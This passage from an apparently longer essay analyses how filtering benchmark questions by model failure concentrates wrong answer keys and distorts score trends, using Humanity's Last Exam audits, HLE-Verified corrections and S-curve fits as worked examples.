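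Suppose a pool of 1,000 candidate questions includes 30 with faulty answer keys, and models never give the answer in a faulty key. If the filter model solves 90% of the 970 sound questions, the builders discard those 873 and keep the other 97, along with all 30 faulty ones. The faulty share rises from 3% of the pool to 30 out of 127, or about 24%, of the retained set.

In general, let e be the faulty share of the pool and μ the share of the sound items that the filter model solves. (In the earlier formulas, μ was the filter model's score on the whole pool.) Then

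faulty share after filtering = e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − μ)).

Filtering multiplies the ratio of faulty to sound items by 1 / (1 − μ), which is 10 in the example and grows as the filter model gets better.

| Sound items the filter model solves | Faulty share if 3% of the pool is faulty | Faulty share if 10% of the pool is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 11% |
| 50% | 6% | 18% |
| 90% | 24% | 53% |
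| 99% | 76% | 92% |

Someone who runs a nearly perfect model over an old test to find its last hard questions will mostly find faulty ones. Strict filtering rules have a similar effect. If a question is kept only when several models all fail it, 1 − μ becomes the share of sound questions that all of them fail, which can't be larger than the share that any single model fails.

The faulty items lower the scores of both weak and strong models. A perfect model would score 97% on the pool but 97 out of 127, or 76%, on the retained set. If the filter model solves 20% of the retained sound items on a rerun, it scores 15% on the whole retained set. A later model that solves 80% of them scores 61%. The real gain on the sound items is 60 points, but the published gain is 46. Faulty items therefore make gains on the retained set look smaller, while excess gain usually makes them look larger, so the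 two effects can partly cancel out.

Models sometimes match a faulty key, either by guessing among a few options or by making the same mistake as the question writer. If they match a quarter of the faulty keys in the example, the faulty share after filtering is 19% instead of 24%. A filter therefore tends to remove errors that models share with the writer and keep those that only the writer made.

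An auditor who has both the retained and the discarded questions can check a random sample of each, using the discards as a control. A model's answer matched the key on every discarded question, so if models rarely match faulty keys, the discards should contain almost no errors. A much higher error rate among the retained questions would suggest that the filter raised the share of faulty questions, although the difference could also arise because experts make more mistakes when they write hard questions.

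### Items that people label differently

Phang and colleagues could look for this effect in their experiment with 18 filter models because five crowdworkers had labelled each item in the SNLI and MNLI evaluation sets. A label became the official answer only if at least three of them chose it. Agreement was very high on the items removed in the first cycle, whichever model did the filtering. Among the items that survived, agreement fell almost steadily as the filter models got stronger.

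On these two datasets, agreement fell steadily as the filter model got stronger, but the number of items left did not. Phang and colleagues doubt that a mixed panel of filter models would solve the problem, since they saw the same pattern with every filter model they tried.

The pattern is what the formula predicts, but low agreement does not prove that the answer key is wrong. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the surviving items were ambiguous, mislabelled, or hard enough for careless people to get wrong. They also cite earlier research in which people genuinely disagreed about what follows from a sentence. If three annotators choose "neutral" and two choose "contradiction", the official answer is "neutral", and a model that answers "contradiction" gets no credit. Phang and colleagues suggest collecting more labels for such items and scoring models on how well they predict the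 full spread of human answers. Filtering could then be a good way to find interesting items, but if models are scored on plain accuracy, a strong filter leaves a test whose results depend heavily on items decided by close votes.

### How many answers in Humanity's Last Exam are wrong

In their preprint on Humanity's Last Exam, Phan and colleagues write that they did not expect human reviewers to verify a solution if this would take more than five minutes. Few graduate-level problems can be checked that fast, so a question with a wrong answer key, which was likely to pass the model filter, also had a fair chance of passing human review. Writers also had a reason to submit any question the models failed, since the organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions, $500 for each of the next 500, and co-authorship for anyone whose question they accepted.

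The organisers ran two audits before release. According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, they recruited students from top American universities to solve a sample of questions in full. When an auditor flagged an error, the auditor, the question's author and the organisers discussed it until they agreed. The first audit found recurring problems, such as open-ended questions and answers that depended on rounded numbers. The organisers removed or revised similar questions across the exam and then audited a new sample. Their final estimate was that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public set. Each sample had 200 questions according to the article and 300 according to the preprint. With either size, sampling error alone could shift the estimate by 4 or 5 points in each direction.

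In 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, published a much higher estimate for part of the exam. It found that 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions, plus or minus 3.7 points, had answers that conflicted directly with peer-reviewed evidence. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of Humanity's Last Exam questions are wrong or misleading* reports that FutureHouse combined human review with AI analysis. That headline overstates the finding, because chemistry and biology make up only about 18% of the exam and an answer that conflicts with a published paper is not always wrong.

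Some of the errors look obvious. One question is which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter, and the official answer is oganesson. FutureHouse objected that only five atoms of oganesson have ever existed, that theory predicts it would be a solid, and that published surveys of the Earth's noble gases leave it out. A model that answered "radon", the rarest noble gas in nature, would have been marked wrong, and the question would have passed the filter.

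The organisers responded with another review, this time of a subset covering biology, chemistry and health. With several reviewers per question and a chance for the author to reply, they found about 18% disagreement. Counting every question to which at least one expert objected raised the figure to 25%, just below FutureHouse's range. The counting rule therefore accounts for about seven of the 11 points between 18% and 29%. The rest could come from chance, the health questions, or FutureHouse's use of AI tools. Chance could also explain the gap between 18% and the 15.4% for the whole exam. The five-minute limit explains why all the audits found so much that the original review had missed, but not why their results differ.

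Neither counting rule gives the true error rate. A single objection may only mean that the reviewer didn't know the relevant paper, and the organisers describe cases where one reviewer knew of a decades-old study that settled the matter. But under the consensus rule, the author and the organisers also have a say, and they have an interest in keeping the question. For the chemistry and biology questions, 18% to 29% seems a reasonable working range for the share that are faulty. Mistakes that no reviewer noticed would raise that share.

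The organisers are right that a question can be disputed without being wrong. Some questions draw on the contributor's own laboratory work, so a literature search can't confirm the answers. Some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option, while outside reviewers looked for papers that would support the answer on its own. One question asks what adult snakeflies have been recorded eating, and the official answer is nectar. FutureHouse found reports of nectar feeding in related insects but not in snakeflies. The question's author says several papers record it in snakeflies, and that three of the other foods occur only in New Zealand, which has no snakeflies. If those papers exist, the question is obscure but sound. However, readers can't tell a correct answer based on private experience from a mistaken one, so such questions are hard to defend in a public test even when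 their answers are right.

Auditors of other tests can avoid much of this argument by reporting both the share of questions that drew at least one expert objection and the share still in dispute after discussion. Two experts would first solve each question in a random sample without seeing the official answer or any model's answer. Questions on which several strong models agree on the same "wrong" answer are a good place to look for errors, but the error rate among them doesn't represent the whole test.

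### What the revised versions changed

Several groups have tried to repair the exam. FutureHouse published HLE Bio/Chem Gold, a smaller set of chemistry and biology questions that both people and its own AI tools had checked. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions in *HLE-Verified*. They work at Alibaba, whose own Qwen models are tested on the exam.

In the first stage, outside experts judged each question, its answer and the accompanying solution. Several leading models also each answered the question eight times, and the team compared their answers with the official one. Internal reviewers weighed both kinds of evidence and passed 668 questions unchanged. In the second stage, two expert teams independently proposed repairs to questions that seemed fixable. Models sometimes suggested repairs too, and internal experts chose the final wording. This produced 1,143 revised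 questions. The remaining 689 stay in the release, labeled "uncertain".

The count of 668 questions, or 27%, understates how many were sound, because many of the revisions fixed only the written solution, which isn't used in scoring. Zhai and colleagues also limited repairs to subjects where they could settle what was correct, so they often classed questions in the humanities and engineering as uncertain because they had no way to check them.

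Model scores give a better estimate. Zhai and colleagues tested models on the text-only questions before and after the corrections, and separately on the questions whose wording or official answer had changed.

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, corrected | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
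| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

If the overall score rose only because of the changed questions, their share of the exam is the overall rise divided by the rise on those questions. For GPT-5.2 this is 9.95 / 38.04, or 26%, and the result is almost the same for four of the other five models. For DeepSeek it is 29%, but the paper's text and table list slightly different scores for that model. So the team changed the wording or the answer of about a quarter of the text-only questions. Some of these changes only repaired notation. In computer science, notation problems made up 95% of the defects in the questions themselves. Among defects in the official answers, though, plainly incorrect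 answers were the most common type in every subject the team repaired.

Grok solved 43% of the corrected questions but, judging from the table, only about 24% of the others. This fits the idea that many of the corrected questions passed the original filter because their answer keys were wrong, not because they were hard. GPT-5.2's calibration error (the mismatch between its stated confidence and its accuracy) also fell from 63 to 28 on these questions after the corrections, because it had been confidently giving answers that were marked wrong under the old key.

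But the repair process could produce the same pattern, because models' answers helped decide which questions to review. Reviewers are likely to recheck a wrong key when models' answers differ from it and to miss it when the answers match. Corrections found this way mostly raise models' scores. The description of the checks doesn't name the models, so it's unclear whether any of them were later tested on the corrected exam. Experts made the final decisions, which limits the bias but doesn't remove it if they had seen the models' answers. Repairs made without those answers would give a less biased estimate.

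One correction shows how hard the judgement can be. The question concerns speculative decoding, a technique in which a draft model proposes the next words and a target model accepts or rejects them. It asks how often the target should accept if both are the same model. The original answer was less than 100%, because graphics chips produce slightly different numbers in the two roles. Zhai and colleagues changed it to 100%, which is what the theory implies. Someone who had run the software might still defend the original answer. The fault lies in the question, which didn't make clear whether it was about the theory or the hardware.

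Phan and colleagues announced the organisers' own revision, HLE-Rolling, on Scale AI's page for the exam, in a version dated 17 September 2026, after a year of internal checks and feedback from outside experts. They also replaced some easy questions with harder ones from their held-out set, but the announcement doesn't define "easy". If it means that current models solved those questions, this is a second round of filtering with stronger models, and everything above applies again, including the concentration of errors. The replacements would then need at least as much checking as the questions that stayed.

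The organisers also produced HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the testing firm's description of its methods, lists HLE-Diamond in the current Intelligence Index and the original exam among the legacy evaluations. The similarity of its name to GPQA Diamond's is no evidence that the two sets share a selection rule. Before interpreting a first score on HLE-Diamond, a reader needs to know whether models' answers affected which 1,000 questions were chosen, and if so, which models'.

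### Keeping a change of version from looking like progress

A chart comparing Claude Opus 4.5's 30.0% on the original exam with Claude Opus 4.6's 46.8% on HLE-Verified would show a gain of 16.8 points. The gain is 9.0 points when both models are scored on the original questions and 8.0 when both are scored on the corrected ones, so about half of the apparent gain comes from the corrections.

The remedy is to run at least one unchanged model on both versions and measure how much its score changes. One model is often not enough, because the change varies by model, from 7.8 points for Gemini 3 Pro to 11.5 for DeepSeek-V3.2 in the table above. The corrections changed the scores of all six models but not their ranking.

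HLE-Rolling needs more care because its changes move scores in opposite directions. Correcting wrong answer keys tends to raise scores, while replacing easy questions with hard ones lowers them, so a model could score the same on two very different versions. The replacements also lower a strong model's score more than a weak one's, because the weak model was already missing many of the easy questions. The models used for comparison should therefore include a recent, strong one. The April 2025 revision cut the exam from about 2,700 questions to 2,500, and the older version was named "HLE-preview". The revision hardly changed the scores of the models of the time, but that is little evidence of how later models would compare across the two versions.

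If the models' old responses were saved, an auditor can regrade them against the new key wherever a revision changed only the official answer. If the revision changed a question's wording, the models have to answer it again. An auditor can also score every model only on the questions that appear unchanged in both versions, such as the 668 that Zhai and colleagues passed in their first stage. Those questions are probably easier than average, because a question was more likely to pass if models agreed with its official answer. Scores on them can show whether one model beats another, but not how well either would do on a corrected version of the whole exam.

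## Reading a trend that starts from a filtered test

A chart of scores over time can mislead even when every model takes the same version of a test and the answer key is correct. Scores don't rise in a straight line as models improve, and filtering the questions changes where on the curve the chart begins.

### Equal progress, unequal gains

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combine results from many tests by assuming that scores follow an S-shaped curve:

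score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is a model's ability, D is the test's difficulty and α is the steepness of the curve. D and α had other meanings in the earlier formulas. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. A model scores 50% when its ability equals the test's difficulty, and the curve flattens towards 0% and 100%.

Suppose α is 1 and a model's ability rises by one unit. If it started at 50%, it now scores 73%, and if it started at 5%, it now scores 12.5%. The same improvement adds 23 points in the middle of the curve but only 7.5 near the bottom. Ratios mislead in the opposite direction, since the first score grew by about half and the second more than doubled. A rise from 5% to 12.5% on a filtered test can therefore look like almost no progress on a chart, yet be reported as a doubling.

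The table shows how models that gain one unit of ability a year perform on two invented tests. The tests are identical except that filtering has made one of them three units harder.

| Year | Unfiltered test (D = 0) | Filtered test (D = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 1 | 73% | 12% |
| 2 | 88% | 27% |
| 3 | 95% | 50% |
| 4 | 98% | 73% |

A straight line fitted to the first three scores rises 19 points a year on the unfiltered test and 11 on the filtered one. A line fitted to all five scores rises 12 points a year on the unfiltered test and 17 on the filtered one. So an analyst who fits a line after two years would conclude that progress is slower on the filtered test, and one who waits until year four would conclude that it is faster, even though ability grew at the same steady rate throughout.

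The usual remedy is to plot log-odds, ln(score / (1 − score)), which straightens the curve. Each year then adds exactly one unit on both tests. But this works only if the S-curve describes the scores well, and log-odds magnify any error in scores near zero.

### What makes the curve steeper

A filter can change α as well as D. In Ho and colleagues' model, α reflects how much a test's tasks vary in difficulty. If all the tasks are about equally hard, a small increase in ability takes models from failing nearly all of them to passing nearly all of them, whereas the score climbs slowly if the tasks range from trivial to very hard.

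Removing the easy items narrows that range. Suppose a pool's items are spread evenly in difficulty from 0 to 10, and a model solves every item below its own ability. A rise in ability from 5 to 6 takes its score from 50% to 60%. If a filter has removed every item below 5, the same rise takes the score from 0% to 20%. The gain is real, but it looks twice as large because the newly solved items are concentrated in a test half the size, as the excess-gain formula describes. On the S-curve with α = 2, one unit of ability takes a model from 5% to 28%, which an analyst who assumed α = 1 would mistake for a gain of two units.

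Weaknesses particular to the filter model also steepen the early part of a trend. Suppose the filter model scores 5% on a rerun and an equally able outside model scores 10%. With α = 1, this difference appears as a false gain of 0.75 units of ability. The same five-point difference in the middle of the scale, from 47.5% to 52.5%, would appear as only 0.2 units. Plotting log-odds therefore corrects the shape of the curve but makes the filter model's penalty at the start of the chart look bigger.

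The score history of a single test can't show how steep its curve is. Ho and colleagues point out that doubling every α and halving every C and D leaves the predicted scores unchanged, so rapid progress on a test with a shallow curve looks the same as slow progress on a test with a steep one. They address this by fitting 179 models and 38 tests together, so that models with scores on several tests put the curves on a common scale. They fix the scale by setting α = 1 and D = 0 for WinoGrande, a commonsense test that its builders filtered with AFLite. That choice does little harm because it sets only the zero point and the unit size.

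Ho and colleagues' method is least reliable for new, hard tests, including strongly filtered tests when they first come out. Few models do well on these, so most scores lie on the flat part of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think their fit probably overestimates how hard such tests are.

### SWAG, HellaSwag and Adversarial NLI

SWAG came out in August 2018 with models scoring under 60%, and BERT reached 86% about two months later. HellaSwag followed in May 2019, with BERT-Large scoring 47.3%. OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that GPT-3 scored 79.3% on HellaSwag when given only a few worked examples, while the best specially trained model of the time scored 85.6%. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives 95.3% for GPT-4, about the same as people score.

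Adversarial NLI also dates from 2019, and its builders also used BERT and a close relative as filter models, but scores on it followed a very different course. In the GPT-3 paper, every smaller version of the model scored at about chance (33%) on all three rounds, and GPT-3 itself, given a few examples, scored between 34% and 40%. A year later, most of the models that Phang and colleagues had trained on ordinary inference data were still near chance on the second and third rounds. Google's *PaLM 2 Technical Report* (2023) then reported scores between 63% and 73% for its largest model, depending on the round. Only models that had not trained on Adversarial NLI's own data stayed near chance for so long. RoBERTa, which had trained on that data, scored about 74% on the first round in the original paper, though only 44% on the third.

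GPT-3 scored 79% on HellaSwag and close to chance on Adversarial NLI, although both tests date from 2019 and were filtered with models from the same family. The filter model alone therefore doesn't determine how fast scores rise. The starting scores explain part of the difference. BERT-Large began at 47.3% on HellaSwag, well above the 25% expected by chance and on the steep part of the curve, while most models began at chance on Adversarial NLI. The material probably mattered too. HellaSwag's wrong endings came from an early language model, and later models became much better at detecting such text. Adversarial NLI's sentences came from people looking for mistakes in reasoning.

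Scores that stay flat at the floor are also weak evidence that models aren't improving. GPT-3 was far better than its smaller versions at many other tasks in the same paper, but it scored only slightly higher than they did on Adversarial NLI.

### Humanity's Last Exam, with and without tools

Scores on Humanity's Last Exam have risen from a few percent to about three quarters in under two years, but the lowest and highest scores were measured under different conditions. The launch scores are for models answering on their own, while the highest recent score is for a model with tools such as web search and code execution.

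| Date | Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch, early 2025 | GPT-4o | 2.7% | – |
| Launch | o1 | 8.0% | – |
| Launch | o3-mini, text questions only | 13.4% | – |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 25.3% | – |
| March 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro, top of the leaderboard | 38.3% | – |
| 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 74.2% |

The scores up to March 2026 are from Phan and colleagues' paper and leaderboard. Fable 5.2's score of 74.2%, achieved with tools, is from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic ran Mythos Preview on the same exam with and without tools, and tools added 7.9 points. If they added about as much for Fable 5.2, it would score roughly 66% without them. This is a guess from one pair of scores, so a chart of scores without tools should leave Fable 5.2 out.

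"With tools" can also mean much more than a search engine. Mythos Preview could search and fetch web pages, run code and work through up to three million tokens of text on a question, with regular summaries to keep the material manageable. Because the exam's questions are public, Anthropic blocked known web pages that discuss them. It also had Claude Opus 4.6 review the transcripts for answers that seemed to have been looked up, and Anthropic marked confirmed cases wrong. A tester who took fewer precautions could report a higher score for the same model.

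On a chart of scores with tools, the filter models to mark are Perplexity's Sonar and the search versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which the organisers used to find and remove easily searched questions. The launch models' scores without tools can't serve as a baseline for this chart.

Refusals can also change a score. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 53%, the highest the firm had recorded on the exam up to then, although the model refused 9% of the questions. If all the refusals counted as wrong answers, the model got about 58% of the other questions right. Anthropic describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model, with extra safeguards on Fable for biology and cybersecurity. Biology and medicine make up 11% of the exam, so a gap between the two models' scores could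 come from the safeguards.

### How much a rebound could explain

The launch scores come from new runs on the finished exam, so they already include any points the filter models regained on questions they had failed by chance during the selection. That recovery therefore can't explain the later rise in scores. For the filter models with published scores, it was at most the 8.0 points that o1 scored, even if o1 had failed every question during the selection.

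A second possibility is that the filter penalized the filter models but not outside models. The largest gap at launch between an outside model and the best filter model was 5.6 points, between o3-mini and o1 on the text questions. Most of that gap seems to come from o3-mini's strength in mathematics, but counting all of it as an effect of the filter gives a generous upper estimate. Recovery and penalty together then come to 13.6 points, less than a quarter of the 56.8% that Mythos Preview scored without tools. If the rise to 56.8% is measured from o1's published 8.0%, only the 5.6 points count, or about 11% of the rise.

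This estimate assumes that the penalty on the filter models was no larger than the gaps visible at launch. A later model could in principle have gained much more than that by answering questions o1 failed while failing questions o1 could answer. But Mythos Preview's lead over o1 is about 1,220 of the exam's 2,500 questions. If none of that lead came from real improvement, Mythos Preview would have to fail roughly as many questions that o1 could answer, and a loss that large would show up on other tests. On Ho and colleagues' combined scale, o1 has an ability of 2.28 and GPT-5, one of its successors, has 2.65. Most of the climb therefore reflects real improvement of some kind. The estimate doesn't show how many points the same improvement would have added on the unfiltered candidate pool.

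### The makers' caution and their forecast

Phan and colleagues warned about small changes near zero and also called the true floor of the models' ability on the exam an open question. The exam's format supports their caution, because about 24% of the questions are multiple choice with at least five options. Someone who guessed on all of those and got everything else wrong would average up to 4.8%. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro all scored less than that at launch. The filter had kept multiple-choice questions that these models answered incorrectly, so a later model could have overtaken all three just by guessing differently.

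The exam also separated weak models poorly. On the August 2025 leaderboard of Phan and colleagues, 21 of the 33 models scored below 10%. Seven of them, scoring between 7.8% and 8.3%, shared 13th place because their margins of error overlapped. An improvement from 7.8% to 8.3% would therefore have been too small for the leaderboard to detect.

In the same 2025 paper, Phan and colleagues thought models could plausibly pass 50% by the end of that year. Models without tools fell short. GPT-5 scored 25.3% in August, and the top score on the organisers' leaderboard was still only 38.3% in March 2026. Models passed 50% during the first half of 2026. Phan and colleagues didn't say whether tools would count, and scores with tools were higher, so the forecast looks better if tools are allowed. The version published in *Nature* in January 2026, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess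 AI capabilities*, repeats the warning about scores near zero but leaves out the forecast.

This forecast was only slightly off, even though the best score on the full exam was 8% when it was made. A straight line through the launch scores would have been almost useless for prediction, because they were all on the flat part of the curve and several came from models used to filter the questions. The makers relied instead on earlier tests, where scores had risen quickly from near zero to near perfect. That worked fairly well here, but the same reasoning applied to Adversarial NLI in 2019 would have predicted a rapid rise that didn't come until years later.

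### A worked fit

An analyst can do better than fitting a line through all the published points. The calculation below uses five models without tools, dated by model version: GPT-4o (November 2024), o1 (December 2024), o3-mini (January 2025), GPT-5 (August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025). The o3-mini score is for text questions only, which is acceptable here because each launch model tested on both versions had scores that differed by at most 0.4 points.

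The first step is to check that every starting score comes from a rerun. The GPT-4o and o1 scores do, assuming the same versions did the filtering. If a paper reports only the result from the filtering run, the models used as filters have to be left off the chart until someone reruns them.

Next, the analyst marks the filter models, here GPT-4o and o1, and chooses a ceiling. The organisers' own audit found expert disagreement on about 15% of the answers, so 85% is a more realistic ceiling than 100%. The transformed score is then

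ln(score / (85% − score)).

This gives −3.42 for GPT-4o, −2.26 for o1, −1.68 for o3-mini, −0.86 for GPT-5 and −0.20 for Gemini 3 Pro. Strictly, the formula should also subtract the chance floor from the score. But GPT-4o scored below a floor of 4.8%, so the subtraction would give a negative number, which has no real logarithm. Scoring below the floor is also a good sign that GPT-4o's score shouldn't anchor a trend. With the floor set at zero, the analyst fits a straight line by least squares, first to all the models, then without the filter models, then without the earliest remaining point.

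| Models in the fit | Points per year | Transformed units per year |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 33 | 2.7 |
| Without the filter models, GPT-4o and o1 | 30 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro only | 46 | 2.3 |

On the transformed scale, dropping the filter models lowers the apparent rate of progress by a third, though it seems to make little difference in points. The transformed scale also removes much of the sharp acceleration that appears in points at the end, because that acceleration came from scores reaching the steep part of the curve. The last row is based on only two scores, and the choice of questions alone gives it a margin of about 0.5 either way. A fair summary is that the transformed score rose by about 2 units a year, and that there is too little data to tell whether the pace changed.

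The filter explains only part of the fall from 2.7 to 1.8. GPT-4o is the only one of the five models that doesn't reason at length before answering, so leaving it out also removes some real progress. An analyst with more data would fit reasoning models separately. Even among reasoning models, accuracy depends on the amount of reasoning. In the *Nature* version, it rose with output length up to about 16,000 tokens and then fell, so a trend that mixes low and high reasoning settings partly reflects the difference in settings.

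Raising the ceiling from 85% to 100% makes little difference for these five models, giving slopes of 2.6, 1.7 and 2.1. The ceiling matters much more near the top of the scale. With tools, the step from Mythos Preview's 64.7% to Fable 5.2's 74.2% is 0.45 units if the ceiling is 100%, 0.77 if it is 85%, and 1.1 if it is 80%. The same 9.5-point gain can look like a slowdown or a speed-up, depending on how many answers in the test's answer key are wrong. Until that error rate is better known, an analyst should report the result for several ceilings.

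The last step is to look at the same models on other tests. Ho and colleagues used 38 tests to build an ability scale, which places GPT-4o at 1.77, o1 at 2.28, o3-mini at 2.29 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The scale is an imperfect substitute for an unfiltered test because some of those tests were filtered too, but no single model was used to filter all of them. Dividing the change in the transformed exam score by the change in ability gives the steepness of the exam's curve.

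| Step | Change in ability | Change in transformed score | Steepness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o1 (both filter models) | 0.51 | 1.15 | 2.3 |
| o3-mini to GPT-5 (both outside models) | 0.36 | 0.82 | 2.3 |
| o1 to GPT-5 (filter to outside model) | 0.37 | 1.41 | 3.8 |

The curve is equally steep within each group but looks much steeper when the comparison crosses from a filter model to an outside one. A penalty on the filter models would produce this pattern, but so would o3-mini's strength in mathematics, which makes up 41% of the exam. The result depends on o3-mini scoring much higher than o1 at almost the same general ability. DeepSeek-R1, another outside reasoning model, scored only 0.7 points more than o1 on the text questions, which suggests a much smaller penalty. The ability estimates also have errors, and a shift of 0.05 in any of them would change the steepness by a tenth or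 more. An analyst who can use only two models should still avoid pairing a filter model with an outside one.

The exam's steepness of 2.3 is more than twice WinoGrande's. We would expect this if filtering had narrowed the exam's range of difficulty, but experts writing only hard questions could have the same effect. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models gain about 0.55 units of ability a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. At that pace, the transformed exam score should rise by about 1.3 a year. The fit without filter models gave 1.8 a year, so the exam's scores seem to have risen somewhat faster than general ability.

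Filtering is only one possible reason for the rise. Progress may have sped up in 2025, or developers may have concentrated on hard academic questions. Some models may also have seen the exam's questions in training. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* lists models released after the exam separately because their developers had access to it. The organisers keep a private set of questions to check for this, but as of August 2025 the leaderboard page of Phan and colleagues reported no scores on it. Testing the same few models on both sets would help show how much of the rise is limited to the public questions.

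### Do filtered tests last longer?

If filtering affects trends consistently, the effect should appear across many tests. The broadest evidence on how a test's construction affects its useful life is the 2026 study of 60 language benchmarks by Akhtar and colleagues. Tests written or curated by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Crowdsourced tests were more saturated, but they were also older on average. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that expert and adversarial design may help a test last, but they name age as a confounding factor.

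Other features that builders often rely on made little difference. Keeping questions private showed no benefit, although only four of the 60 tests were private. Open-ended answers did no better than multiple choice. In a joint analysis, a test's age and number of questions were most consistently linked to saturation, and larger tests were less saturated. The effect of age was modest and not statistically significant on its own. About 43% of tests less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those older than five years.

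The study records who or what produced each test's items but not whether items were kept because models failed them, so it can't isolate the effect of filtering. Filtered tests are spread across its categories. Humanity's Last Exam was written by experts and filtered with models, so either the expert writing or the filtering could explain its low saturation. Adversarial NLI and HellaSwag both relied on crowdworkers, but their scores rose at very different speeds.

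The saturation index from Akhtar and colleagues compares the gap between the first and fifth models on a leaderboard with the uncertainty in their scores at a single moment, so it doesn't measure how quickly scores rise. Humanity's Last Exam counts as unsaturated because 11.4 points separated its top five models. LiveBench, a regularly updated test, counts as almost completely saturated because its top models are within 1.1 points of each other, at about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues also list BIG-Bench Hard among the tests that have held up well, although its scores had already passed 90%. A test can have little room left for higher scores and still show a gap between its top five models, especially if its leaderboard is out of date.

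Akhtar and colleagues have published their data, so someone could add each test's filter rule and the time scores took to rise from a quarter to three quarters of the way between the floor and a realistic ceiling. They would also need to record the length of the flat stretch at the start, which that measure leaves out and where filtering hides progress most. The comparison would still be rough, because there are only 60 tests and filtering is more common among recent and expert-written ones.

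## Building a filtered test whose early scores can be interpreted

Interpreting scores on a filtered test would take much less guesswork if its builders kept and published the right records. Builders also make choices that limit what any record can show, starting with whether to select questions because models fail them.

### The case against filtering, and the reply

Bowman and Dahl advise against building a test from questions a model fails. By their standard, a clear improvement on a good test should carry over to any other reasonable test of the same task. It may not carry over if the filter has removed questions that test skills the task requires but the filter model already had.

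Bowman and Dahl warn that a filtered test can also reward models that are "different without being better". A team could exploit this by training a model on none of the text that the filter model learned from, so that the two make different mistakes. Bowman and Dahl cite no team that has done so, but the effect can also arise unintentionally. The invented model that correctly answers 60 questions M fails, and fails 60 that M answers correctly, gains 15 points on the retained set.

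Builders reply that scores on unfiltered tests approach the maximum too soon. Bowman and Dahl accept that this is a problem and propose larger tests with more reliable labels, but these are expensive. Going from 98% to 98.1% removes the same share of a model's errors as going from 80% to 81%, but detecting it takes a hundred times as many items by their estimate, or about twelve times as many by a standard sample-size formula. They calculate that labelling 500,000 simple items ten times each would cost over $1 million. A filter is a cheaper way to make differences visible, since it drops many items that every good model gets right.

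Recent tests support the builders' case for filtering. *APEX-Accounting* (2026), which groups its tasks into settings called worlds, started with 599 candidate tasks. Leading models scored too high on these to be easily told apart, so the builders kept only the hardest worlds. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes ArXivMath, a set of questions drawn each month from new mathematics papers. A model helps to write and check the questions, but no step drops a question because a model solved it. In August 2026 the builders made the set harder by favouring open problems that a recent paper had settled, and 25 of that month's 57 questions came from such papers. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol still scored 96.5% on the month's set.

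In a 2026 podcast from the research group Epoch AI, Greg Burnham, who leads its benchmarking team, argues that a test is useful even if a model scores 100% on it at release, because it puts a number on what had been a vague impression of progress. That is true of a single measurement, but such a test can't show whether the next model is better. Burnham also suggests trying a small batch of questions on models before spending months on the rest. The builder can then abandon an easy kind of question without selecting individual questions by whether models fail them.

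Bowman and Dahl's objection counts most strongly against publishing only the retained questions. If builders also keep scoring models on a sample of the discarded questions, they can see when a new model has lost skills that the filtered test doesn't measure. Bowman and Dahl do see a place for adversarial contests alongside an ordinary test. In these contests, people try to fool each of several models, and the organisers compare how hard each one is to fool. Because each model faces questions aimed at its own weaknesses, no single model's weaknesses determine the questions for all of them.

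### Finding hard questions without using models

GPQA's builders selected questions by how people did on them. Experts tried one another's questions, which let the builders check, for example, that chemistry questions were hard for physicists. OpenAI's *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) reports that GPT-4 scored 39% when GPQA came out in November 2023 and GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later, against an expert baseline of 70%. The starting score of 39% needs no correction for a model filter and was already above the 25% expected from guessing.

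Burnham credits the test's two-year life to this expensive checking. But different questions are hard for people and for models, so choosing questions that people find hard doesn't guarantee that a test will leave models room to improve. Repeating GPQA's procedure today would probably produce a test on which the leading models already score near the top.

Another option is to calculate difficulty from the problems themselves. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) ranked 1,280 engineering items by features such as whether a shortcut gives the wrong answer. It took about the top 10% of each family of problems and fixed this selection before running any model. This method avoids penalizing particular models, but it works only where a formula can predict difficulty. The paper later dropped one item, T03, because Claude Sonnet 5 solved it. One such exception matters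 little, but a builder who makes many is filtering on a model.

Some tasks have adjustable difficulty. In MirrorCode, a test that Epoch AI developed with METR, a model has to rebuild an existing program by reading its documentation and watching it run. The builders can make the task harder by choosing longer programs, and can keep the shorter ones in the test to detect any lost skills. Even so, models had mastered many of the early tasks before the test came out.

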